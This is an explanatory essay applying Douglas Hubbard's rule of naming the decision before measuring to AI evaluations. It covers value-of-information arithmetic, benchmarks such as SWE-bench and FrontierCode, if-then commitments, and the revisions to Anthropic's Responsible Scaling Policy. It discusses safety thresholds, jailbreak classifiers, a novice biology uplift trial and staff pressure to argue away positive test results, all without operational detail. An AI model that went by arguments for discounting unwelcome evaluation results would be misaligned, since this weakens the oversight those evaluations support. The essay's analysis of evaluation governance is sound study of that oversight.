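# Naming the decision before measuring: Hubbard's rule and AI evaluations

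## Hubbard's rule and the arithmetic behind it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software or whether it misleads its users. Companies, governments and independent researchers run many of these tests but disagree about their purpose. Some want every evaluation to serve a decision named beforehand, such as whether to release a model. Some would also decide how they will respond before the result comes in. Others think that much useful measurement has to start before anyone knows which decision it will inform.

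Business consulting has a closely similar rule about naming the decision first. In *How to Measure Anything* (second edition, 2010), Douglas Hubbard told managers that a measurement is worth making only if it could change what somebody does, so the decision has to come before the measurement. AI authors who argue along these lines do not appear to credit him, and the similarity is probably best treated as a parallel rather than a sign of his influence. Hubbard stated the idea plainly and attached a calculation to it.

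### The decision before the measurement

When Hubbard asks people at his seminars what "measurement" means, they usually answer with something like "finding the exact number". He thinks this is why they call so many things immeasurable. His own definition is "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". By this definition, a survey that narrows a sales forecast is a measurement even if the range stays fairly wide, and so is news that moves the chance of winning a lawsuit from 50% to 70%. He draws on Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948 and defined information as the amount of uncertainty a signal removes.

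Once measuring means reducing uncertainty, it makes sense to ask whose uncertainty, about what, and how much the reduction is worth to them. This leads to Hubbard's rule that a proposed measurement "simply has no value" if nobody can identify a decision it could affect and explain how.

Hubbard learned this early, in the late 1980s, when he was a consultant at the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand working for a small regional bank that wanted to streamline its reporting. The bank's branches sent in more than 60 reports every week. Regulators required only a minority of them; the rest existed because some manager had once wanted to know something. Hubbard asked the managers which decisions the optional reports supported. They could name only a few cases in which a report had changed a decision or could change one, and most of the reports that supported no decision went unread. Years later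 he asked staff in the Office of the US Secretary of Defense the same question about their weekly and monthly reports and got much the same answer.

A vague purpose does not satisfy the rule. Managers have told Hubbard that they measure a project's performance to track its progress, which he regards as circular. The rule requires them to say what they would do differently if they knew more about its progress, such as cancel the project, speed it up, or move money around inside it. In the third edition of the book (2014), he says a decision requires at least two options, real doubt about which is best, harmful consequences if the choice is wrong, and a person or body who makes the choice. He criticizes management dashboards for the same reason. Firms fill them with data and hope that a manager will spot trouble and know at once how to respond, when the firms could have worked out in advance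 that, for example, a 10% shortfall in a region's sales would trigger a particular corrective project.

The third edition's chapter *Clarifying the Measurement Problem* lists five questions to answer before measuring anything. What decision is the measurement supposed to support? What is being measured, in terms of observable consequences, and how does it matter to the decision? How much do you know about it now? How does the uncertainty create risk for the decision, and is there a threshold at which the better action changes? What is more information worth?

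Hubbard's work for the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows the effect of asking the early questions. The department had to choose among seven proposed computer-security projects costing about $130 million over five years, and it wanted to measure "IT security". Until then, it had counted the people who finished security training and the desktop computers with certain software installed. Hubbard asked what the staff would see if security improved, and found that nobody had thought about it in detail. After some workshops, they agreed on a list of bad events (virus attacks, break-ins, disasters such as a fire in a data centre) and the costs of each. "Better security" now meant fewer or milder events from that list, and the department could judge each project by how far it reduced them.

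Hubbard calls the whole procedure Applied Information Economics. It has five steps:

1. Define the decision and the uncertain quantities that bear on it.
2. Work out what you know now, and state it as ranges and probabilities.
3. Compute the value of additional information about each quantity. If no measurement would repay its cost, go straight to step 5.
4. Measure where the value is high, then return to step 3.
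5. Make the decision and act on it.

The second step relies on people's judgement, which is unreliable without training. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, security experts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value. For example, they estimated that a single department-wide virus attack would affect between 25,000 and 65,000 people. *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), an article Hubbard wrote with Douglas Samuelson for the magazine Analytics, draws on data from more than 900 people whom Hubbard's firm had trained. Before training, people who said they were 90% certain might be right less than 60% of the time. After about half a day of practice, roughly 80% of them could state odds that matched how often they were right.

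### What a measurement is worth

The third step turns the rule into arithmetic. Hubbard credits this arithmetic to decision theory, a branch of mathematics where the solution was known by the 1950s. The *expected opportunity loss* of a choice is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the gap between what the wrong choice gives you and what the best alternative would have given you. The *value of information* is how much a measurement can be expected to reduce the expected opportunity loss.

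Hubbard's example is a firm deciding whether to run an advertising campaign. If the campaign works, the firm makes $40 million. If it fails, the firm loses the $5 million it spent. Experts put the chance of failure at 40%.

| Choice | If the campaign works (60%) | If the campaign fails (40%) | Expected opportunity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | No loss | $5 million lost | 40% × $5 million = $2 million |
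| Reject | $40 million forgone | No loss | 60% × $40 million = $24 million |

Approving the campaign has an expected loss of $2 million, compared with $24 million for rejecting it, so approval is the *default decision*, the one the firm would make if it learned nothing more. Perfect information would reduce the expected loss from $2 million to zero, so the firm should never pay more than $2 million to find out how the campaign will do. The $24 million doesn't affect this limit because the firm was not going to reject the campaign anyway.

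A second calculation gives the same answer. Approving the campaign without knowing the outcome is worth 60% of $40 million minus 40% of $5 million, or $22 million on average. A firm that knew the outcome beforehand would run the campaign only when it was going to work, and would make 60% of $40 million, or $24 million on average, which is $2 million more.

The link between the arithmetic and the rule is clearest when measurements are imperfect, as real ones are. Hubbard does not extend his example to this case, but his numbers allow it. With $40 million to gain and $5 million to lose, approving remains the better bet until the chance of failure passes about 89%. Suppose the firm can first run a pilot campaign that gives a bad result for nine in ten of the campaigns that would fail and, wrongly, for one in ten of those that would work. After a bad result, the chance of failure is only about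 86%, so the firm should still approve. Both results lead to the same action, so the pilot is worth nothing, even though it tells the firm a good deal about its campaign. If the false alarms fall to one in twenty, a bad result implies a 92% chance of failure, which is enough to stop the campaign. The expected opportunity loss then falls from $2 million to $1.4 million, making the pilot worth $600,000.

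Most business questions are about quantities, so Hubbard reworks the example with a range of possible sales. An expert is 90% sure that the campaign will sell between 100,000 and 1 million extra units. Each unit brings in $25, so the firm needs to sell 200,000 extra units to recover its $5 million. To find the value of perfect information, Hubbard divides the range of possible sales into many thin slices. For each slice below 200,000, he multiplies the loss by its probability, then adds up the results. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, he gets about $337,500. This is far below $2 million because a loss is now much less likely (roughly one chance in ten) and most possible losses are partial.

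Hubbard advises measuring a little, recalculating, and then deciding whether to go on. The first few observations usually remove more uncertainty than the next few, and the cost of each further reduction climbs steeply as certainty approaches. As a rough guide, he aims to spend about 10% of the value of perfect information, and sometimes as little as 2%. His belief that the value of information rises fastest at the start is less safe as a general rule. In the pilot example, improvements in accuracy add no value until the test is good enough to overturn the default.

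The formula also ignores attitudes to risk. It treats a 40% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a sure loss of $2 million. Hubbard defends this by arguing that a measurement usually costs little compared with the decision it informs, and that even cautious people are close to risk-neutral about small bets. Specialists account for attitudes to risk in more than one way. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a recent prize-winning paper in decision analysis, distinguishes the price a person would pay for information from the gain in expected utility (roughly, satisfaction rather than money) they would get from it. Within a single decision problem, these two measures are certain to rank sources of information in the same order only for people with particular attitudes to risk.

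Informing decisions is only one of the reasons Hubbard gives for information having value to a business. The third edition's chapter *Quantifying the Value of Information* lists two more: information can affect how other people behave, and it can have a market price. If employees work harder because someone is measuring their productivity, the extra output is a return on the measurement, whatever management does with the figures. To illustrate market price, Hubbard describes a company that counts traffic at city intersections and sells the counts to firms choosing sites for shops. The company can profit from the counts without using them for any decision of its own. Elsewhere, Hubbard acknowledges that people also measure things out of curiosity, as archaeologists do with clay pottery.

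Hubbard gives these concessions little space, but they matter because they make "no decision, no value" false by his own account, if taken literally. A measurement that changes the behaviour of the people being observed can be worth doing even if no decision depends on it. The third edition is a little more careful and limits the rule to "the context of management". The rule still holds as a strong presumption, so someone who proposes a measurement without identifying a decision should be able to say which of the other benefits they expect.

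### The measurement inversion

Hubbard's best-known empirical claim came from applying the third step with his clients. By 1999 he had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain variables, such as development costs or the rate at which staff would take up a new system. He computed the value of further information about each variable, and for most it was zero. Clients had routinely never measured the few variables with high values, and had often left them out of their earlier business cases. One example was the chance that the project would be cancelled. Further information usually had little or no value for the variables on which clients had spent the most effort. Hubbard named this pattern the *measurement inversion*. He reported it again after 40 more projects, in fields from military logistics to venture capital, and by 2014 Hubbard and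 Samuelson counted more than 80 analyses.

Hubbard offers three explanations. People measure what they already know how to measure. Managers prefer measurements likely to bring good news. And people who have never worked out what information is worth cannot tell whether a measurement is too expensive. One consumer credit company asked him to assess the benefits of an investment of more than $100 million, but balked at a study costing $100,000 and offered $25,000, which he declined.

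The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because all of it comes from Hubbard's own consulting work, his clients had chosen to hire a measurement specialist, and he sells the remedy. The pattern also has a less damning explanation, since his calculation gives the value of *more* information. A firm that has tracked its costs for twenty years will have a narrow range for them, so another year of cost data will be worth little, but the earlier data may still have been useful. And if most of the variables in a model have no information value, even a firm that chose what to measure at random would spend most of its effort on them.

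These doubts don't apply to one of his cases, because it compares estimates with what actually happened. A large British insurer employed three or four people full time to count "function points", a measure of software complexity, so that it could predict how much work its projects would take. This was the largest measurement effort in their department, and the insurer had records for over 300 projects. Hubbard compared the function-point estimates with the project managers' first guesses and with the effort the projects actually took. Counting function points changed the estimates but, on average, brought them no closer to the actual effort.

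Even people who like the method find it hard to apply in full. In *We've Been Thinking About Measurement All Wrong*, Ian David Moss warmly recommends the book to charities and foundations and calls the technique "fundamentally sound". But he usually has to adapt and simplify it substantially before the people involved will accept it, even when they have read the book. He also complains that Hubbard never says when a decision is worth modeling explicitly, given that people make most decisions by intuition, and covers complex systems and extremely rare events too briefly.

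The complaint about rare events concerns the arithmetic itself. Expected opportunity loss is the probability of being wrong multiplied by the loss from being wrong, and Hubbard can trust his experts' probabilities because he has tested those experts on many questions with known answers. A person who puts the chance of an unprecedented disaster at one in ten thousand has no such track record. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the expected loss from ignoring the danger is ten times larger, and so is the most that anyone should pay to learn more about it.

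## The case for tying each AI evaluation to a decision

In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed something close to a milder version of Hubbard's rule for AI evaluations. They want evaluation designers to state who will use the result, for which decision, and which result would change that decision. Designers don't have to promise that anyone will act on the result. A company could write that a high score on a hacking test would probably make it delay a release, then release the model anyway after a high score. Writing the statement, which takes about a paragraph, would still have made the designer check whether the test could matter to anyone.

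### What supporters ask for

One complaint behind these proposals is that scores reach people who cannot use them. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which managers deciding whether to adopt an AI tool mostly have scores from benchmarks that developers designed to help improve models. A manager who reads that a model has an "11% hallucination rate" rarely learns what it is 11% of, for which users, or under what conditions.

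The AI researcher Richard Ngo had made a similar complaint about safety tests two years earlier. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024), he worried that much of the work followed the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He judged proposals by four criteria: whether anyone could measure the thing rigorously, whether the test gave a signal across a wide range of capability, whether it looked for clearly worrying capabilities, and whether it would motivate useful responses. He often saw proposals that failed all four. On the last criterion, he argued that safety evaluations exist to mark the points at which people will act. Researchers who don't know what action their test should prompt would often do more good by working that out, especially since it may be that nobody else is doing so. Ngo offered these views as a concern rather than a firm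 conclusion. He also expected model releases, demonstrations and warning shots to drive action better than evaluations do.

His criterion about range is a useful check on the others. A test with a single pass mark is informative only while models score close to that mark, so a designer who names the result that would change a decision should still report how far above or below it each model scores.

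The most explicit request to tie evaluations to decisions comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluation results. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run or rely on evaluations, and drew up a long checklist. Under "decision linkage", evaluators state which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as shipping a model, redesigning it or monitoring it more closely. They also state who the audience is, what decisions those readers should use the results for, and which uses they should avoid. The checklist asks for "any decision linkage", which allows for an evaluation that has none, and evaluators can leave fields blank. Many probably will, given that when Reuel and colleagues looked at public documentation for 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark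 had information for only 10.7% of the fields they tracked.

An evaluation can inform many decisions besides whether to launch. In *From More to Better* (2026), Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, who include staff of Netflix, Spotify, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, write about experiments on digital products. They hold that each metric and evaluation "should have a clear role in decision-making", but they don't want every evaluation to determine a launch. A test of one kind of debugging, for example, can show developers a weakness to fix in a coding tool. Whether that weakness should also block the launch depends on how often users run into it and how much harm it does. Other tests act as guardrails, where a rare but damaging failure can stop a launch even though average quality has improved. They want each test to have a role partly because every added evaluation makes the whole set harder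 to interpret. They disagree about how to solve this problem. Some would build better infrastructure for running and inspecting large numbers of evaluations, while others would measure how each metric relates to long-term goals such as keeping users.

Chou and colleagues also describe experiments that will never lead to a launch, some of which Netflix runs to check its statistical models. In their account, an experiment has learning value if it either changes a relevant belief or informs a later action. Hubbard's position is stricter, because he would ask which decision the changed belief would inform.

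A decision can also come well before launch. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example about a firm called RobotCorp. The decision in the example was at first whether to deploy a product, but it became whether to keep paying for the safety controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. The template has entries for the decision, the person making it (here the head of product development), its purpose, and whether a mistake would be reversible. Reversibility matters for test design because a firm can accept weaker evidence for a choice it can undo.

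Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, go furthest in describing how to find the decision. Before anyone picks a metric, a team interviews the people who will use the AI system, be responsible for it or be affected by it. The team then writes a short "Context Brief" listing those people, the decision points (such as whether to go ahead with a pilot), the main uncertainties, and the evidence needed.

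Holmes and colleagues use the example of an invented rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. Recruiters are short of time and tend to trust the candidates at the top of the list. So the operator needs to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the software's summary before the application itself. It could not learn this by testing the ranking model alone. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an invented case cannot show how well the method works amid real office politics and budgets, and that many organizations lack the skills or up-to-date records it requires.

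### How the choice shapes the test

The best argument for naming the decision early is that different decisions need different evidence. *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a Microsoft position paper (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), gives the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified instance may be enough to justify restricting access, and knowing how often it happens would add little. The same instance is little help in choosing between two versions of a product, which requires testing both under matched conditions. The paper's procedure therefore starts with the instruction "Begin with the decision" and has the team state the proposed action, the alternatives, and the exact claim that would have to be true to justify the action. Chou and colleagues make a similar point about simulated users. A simulation that screens ideas only has to separate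 the promising ones from the rest, whereas one that informs a launch has to get the size of the benefits and harms roughly right.

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when a test ignores the decision it might inform. It is a set of real programming problems on which an automated grader marks an AI system's code as right or wrong, but a software project's maintainers, the people in charge of it, must decide whether to accept the code. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would not have merged, or accepted, about half of the changes that had passed the grader. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the finding shows a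 gap between the score and the maintainers' decisions rather than a limit on what AI can do.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the decision to merge or refuse a code change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and decided what "mergeable" means there. They divided the marking criteria into blockers, which a change must meet to be accepted, and non-blockers such as readability. Code that fails any blocker scores zero.

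In one task, the model had to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but if somebody later changed where the function sent its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. A blocker in the marking criteria ruled this out, although an ordinary test of the program's output would have passed it.

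Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method and has 43% more blocking criteria. The top model at its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The score is easier to act on than a plain count of correct answers because it represents a decision maintainers make every week, whether to merge a change. It is still a proxy, since nobody merges the code, and maintainers' decisions can be inconsistent. METR also gave its maintainers human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only about 68%. For a manager choosing which model to buy, which is a different decision, Cognition's figures on the cost of each attempt may matter as much as the score.

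Naming the decisive result in advance also stops people from picking a pass mark to suit the score. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes setting a minimum score for each aspect of performance before the results arrive. Its developers admit that they set no minimums for their own trial of a system that writes reports about statistical findings. The system averaged 0.92, but with a minimum of 0.80 on every aspect it would have failed on two, comparing methods and stating limitations. Once the scores were in, people could cite the average to argue for release or the 0.80 minimum to argue against it. Stating the decisive result beforehand makes that harder, even if the company can still change its mind.

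This works only if people fill in the form sincerely. Palia and colleagues warn that their record could become "compliance theater" if organizations reward staff for completing it instead of for reasoning well. They want the record to keep "insufficient evidence" as an acceptable entry and to name whoever accepted the remaining uncertainty.

### An invented release decision

Suppose a company must either release a model or hold it back, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would lose $500 million, and holding back a safe one would lose $20 million. The expected opportunity loss is $50 million for releasing (10% of $500 million) and $18 million for holding back (90% of $20 million), so the default decision is to hold the model back.

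Now the company considers a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 are dangerous. The test flags 90 of the dangerous models and 180 of the safe ones, and the company holds them all back. It releases the other 730, including 10 dangerous ones. The 10 bad releases lose 5,000 and the 180 needless holds lose 3,600, an average of 8.6 per model. The test cuts the expected loss from 18 to 8.6, so it is worth up to 9.4.

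A test that catches only 50% of dangerous models, with the same false alarm rate, is worth nothing. Of the 770 models it passes, 50 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has a 6.5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing is the better choice only when that chance is below about 3.8%, where the expected losses from releasing the model and holding it back are equal. The company should therefore hold the model back after either result, just as the firm in the advertising example should approve its campaign regardless of the less accurate pilot's result.

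If the company has already decided to release, perhaps because it has promised customers a date, even a perfect test has no value for that choice. The test might still inform other choices, such as how closely to watch the model after release. If the designer had to write down which result would stop the release, they would discover the problem before paying for the test, without doing any arithmetic.

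*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) starts from the idea that evaluation has value to a firm only through a repair that depends on it, which is close to Hubbard's rule. In the deployment it describes, evaluation findings arrived every two weeks for five months, but the firm changed its live product only three times. Repairs seem to have been scarcer than information, but the record would look the same if the firm had been saving up fixes for a few large updates.

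### If the numbers are guesses

The obvious objection is that the 9.4 is a guess, because nobody knows the chance that a new model is dangerous or what a disaster would cost.

That is true of the 9.4, but some of the conclusions are more robust. The table changes one guess at a time and keeps the cost of holding back a safe model at 20. In every row, the default is to hold the model back.

| Chance of danger | Loss from a dangerous release | Value of the test that catches 90% | Value of the test that catches 50% |
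|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 500 | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 500 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 250 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The better test could change the decision over a wide range of guesses. With the original losses, it has some value if the chance of danger is between about 1% and 24%. With the chance fixed at 10%, it has some value for any loss between 40 and 1,440. People who disagree substantially about the risk could therefore still agree that the test is worth something, though they might disagree about how much to pay for it.

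The conclusion about the weaker test is more sensitive to the numbers used. The test is worth nothing with the original numbers, but halving either the chance of danger or the loss gives it a small value. Anyone who wants to cancel the test because of the original numbers should check them first.

The last row matters most for AI safety. When a dangerous release would lose 2,000, even the better test is worth nothing, because a clean result no longer makes release the better choice. To change the decision, the test would have to catch about 93% of dangerous models, compared with about 71% when the loss was 500. The worse the possible disaster, the more accurate a test must be before a clean result can justify a release. This holds whatever the exact figures are, and it is a problem for evaluators because they have few known dangerous models to check their tests against.

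A test cannot help with a choice that the company has already made, and this conclusion requires no numbers. The moderate view relies mostly on this kind of reasoning. Under it, people name the choice and the result that would change it, which they can often do even when they cannot give a probability.

Companies that do use numbers have a reason to choose convenient ones. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, acknowledges that a company could pick a loss figure or a safety margin that favours approval. It therefore asks the company to declare the figures and the decision rule before reading the results. This prevents a company from adjusting its guesses to fit a bad score, but one that wants to release a system can still start with a low estimate of the harm. Outsiders can object to that estimate only if the company publishes it.

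## If-then commitments: fixing the response before the result

A company can name the result that would change its decision and still ignore that result when it arrives. An if-then commitment is meant to prevent this. The company promises in advance that if a model has a certain capability, it will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which gives him a financial interest in the company.

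### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is about AI help with chemical and biological weapons. It starts with a *tripwire capability*, the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (more than 10%, for instance) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise.

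If a model has this capability, the company must reliably prevent even determined users from getting such advice from it. It must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

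Tests cannot show exactly when a model reaches the tripwire, so Karnofsky suggests a safety buffer, in which the company adds the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is fairly near. He also allows for an escape clause that lets a company stop keeping its commitment if a rival that is not keeping one gets close to building more capable models.

Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about AI could accept an if-then commitment. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon would expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive would expect to pay for little more than testing. The commitment also gives evaluation designers a "clear, action-relevant goal", finding out whether a model is close to the capability that would trigger the safeguards. Hubbard similarly advises firms to plan their responses before measuring, but a firm makes that plan for its own use and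 can drop it freely, while an AI company makes its commitment to outsiders who could be harmed if the company breaks it.

### From the ideal experiment to question sets

Nobody could run the experiment that would settle whether a model has the tripwire capability. Experimenters would have to recruit capable people without relevant expertise, give some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and tell them all to build and release a weapon. The model would have the capability if the people using it succeeded reasonably often and did better than the others.

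Karnofsky uses this as the starting point for tests that people can run. In the closest substitute, novices do laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve something harmless. In another experiment, a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over Slack. This doesn't directly test any existing model, but it shows where novices most need help, and the transcripts can supply questions for automated tests, which might ask a model to diagnose what has gone wrong from a participant's photo. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and in 2024 most evaluations were relatively simple tests of this kind.

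Question sets are informative mainly when a model does badly. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that answers poorly is probably not a dangerous adviser, but one that answers well might or might not be. Once models start passing, we can learn much about the danger only from the slower, more expensive experiments.

### What happened at Anthropic

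Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around if-then commitments in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, covered models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

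The first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", intended to leave room for growth in a model's scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

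In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that any model had crossed the threshold. Its models were passing most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, says the earlier versions led it to build better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

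Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He believes that without something very like it, the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. Much of the work was coordinating teams with other priorities, which had to run the classifiers in live products, keep them cheap to run, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. A public goal made it harder for these teams to put the work off. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

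Anthropic also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its results fell in what it calls the *zone of ambiguity*, too strong to show that risk is low but not strong enough to show that it is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but reports that the results "remain ambiguous", partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

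*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. Participants received safety training and some practice with AI models, but no laboratory protocols or instruction in using the equipment.

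The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

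That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success, and too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to rule out either. The results make a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models look unlikely, but the paper is dated February 2026, when companies were already releasing newer models.

This may be the trial Anthropic supported, but Anthropic did not name that trial, and Karnofsky still described its results as forthcoming on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper. If the two are the same, the trial began about a month after Anthropic activated its safeguards, so it came too late to affect whether Anthropic introduced them. Its results could still have informed a decision to relax the safeguards or strengthened the case for other companies to act.

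### How consequences distort results

The next thresholds worried Karnofsky more. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause, possibly for years, or something with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would do the public little good.

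In 2026 Karnofsky argued that this put enormous pressure on the risk assessment itself, because staff had a strong incentive to conclude that a model lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, though he says he felt the pressure. The assessments did leave room for pressure to influence them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

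The invented release decision shows how much harm pressure to dismiss test results could do. The test flags 90 of 100 dangerous models and 180 of 900 safe ones. If staff dismiss half of these positive results, and are no better than chance at picking out the false alarms, the company releases 45 more dangerous models and 90 more safe ones.

| For every 1,000 models | Company acts on every positive | Staff argue away half |
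|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 10 | 55 |
| Safe models held back | 180 | 90 |
| Loss from dangerous releases | 5,000 | 27,500 |
| Loss from needless holds | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Average loss per model | 8.6 | 29.3 |

Someone who trusts the test and releases every model reported as clear can expect to lose 29.3 per model, compared with 18 for holding every model back without testing. For them, the test becomes worse than no test once staff argue away more than about 23% of positives. Someone who knew that staff were arguing away positives would ignore the test and hold every model back, so the test would be worth nothing to them.

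Someone can honestly dismiss a positive result as a false alarm, and will usually be right, because two-thirds of the flagged models are safe. If staff could tell which results were false alarms, overruling those would reduce the losses. The problem is overruling a result because its consequences are unwelcome. A commitment makes a test more useful by forcing the company to act on a positive result, but the more burdensome the required action is, the more tempting it becomes to decide that the result was not really positive.

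### Version 3.0 and its revisions

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which Karnofsky led the development of, took effect on 24 February 2026 and is meant to remove this temptation. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous it thinks its models are. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals chosen to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals, but missing one does not oblige it to delay a model.

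The more demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. This change removes the pause that earlier versions of its policy had implied. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do about a finding of high risk, and the Risk Report must explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. This is closer to the milder view, in which a company states what the evidence is for without fixing its response in advance.

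Version 3.4 contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether commitments like this one apply.

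Earlier revisions in April and May 2026 were smaller. Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, and changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

The threshold for automated research soon tested the new arrangement. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice its normal pace, with automation plausibly causing a substantial part of the increase. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures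 that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. If a long pause had depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, people would have had strong reason to dispute the measurement.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This fits Karnofsky's view that honesty is easier when a finding has less drastic consequences. The filing is weak evidence for that view, because companies also have legal reasons to disclose serious risks to investors. The finding did not trigger a pause. The policy's plans for this point include security research, central records of critical AI development, and outside review of Risk Reports. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

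The Roadmap has had at least one concrete success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal to match or exceed all its bug-bounty participants combined at finding certain jailbreaks. Other goals were less demanding. By early April, for example, Anthropic had met a goal to launch some research projects.

### The dispute over broken commitments

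Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later Anthropic replaced it. Critics see this as a broken promise, and the harshest conclude that a commitment its author can rewrite was never binding. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, similarly complains that all the leading companies write their own thresholds, run their own tests and judge their own compliance. Version 2.2 gives critics some support, because in the month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it also made what it called a minor revision to the security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

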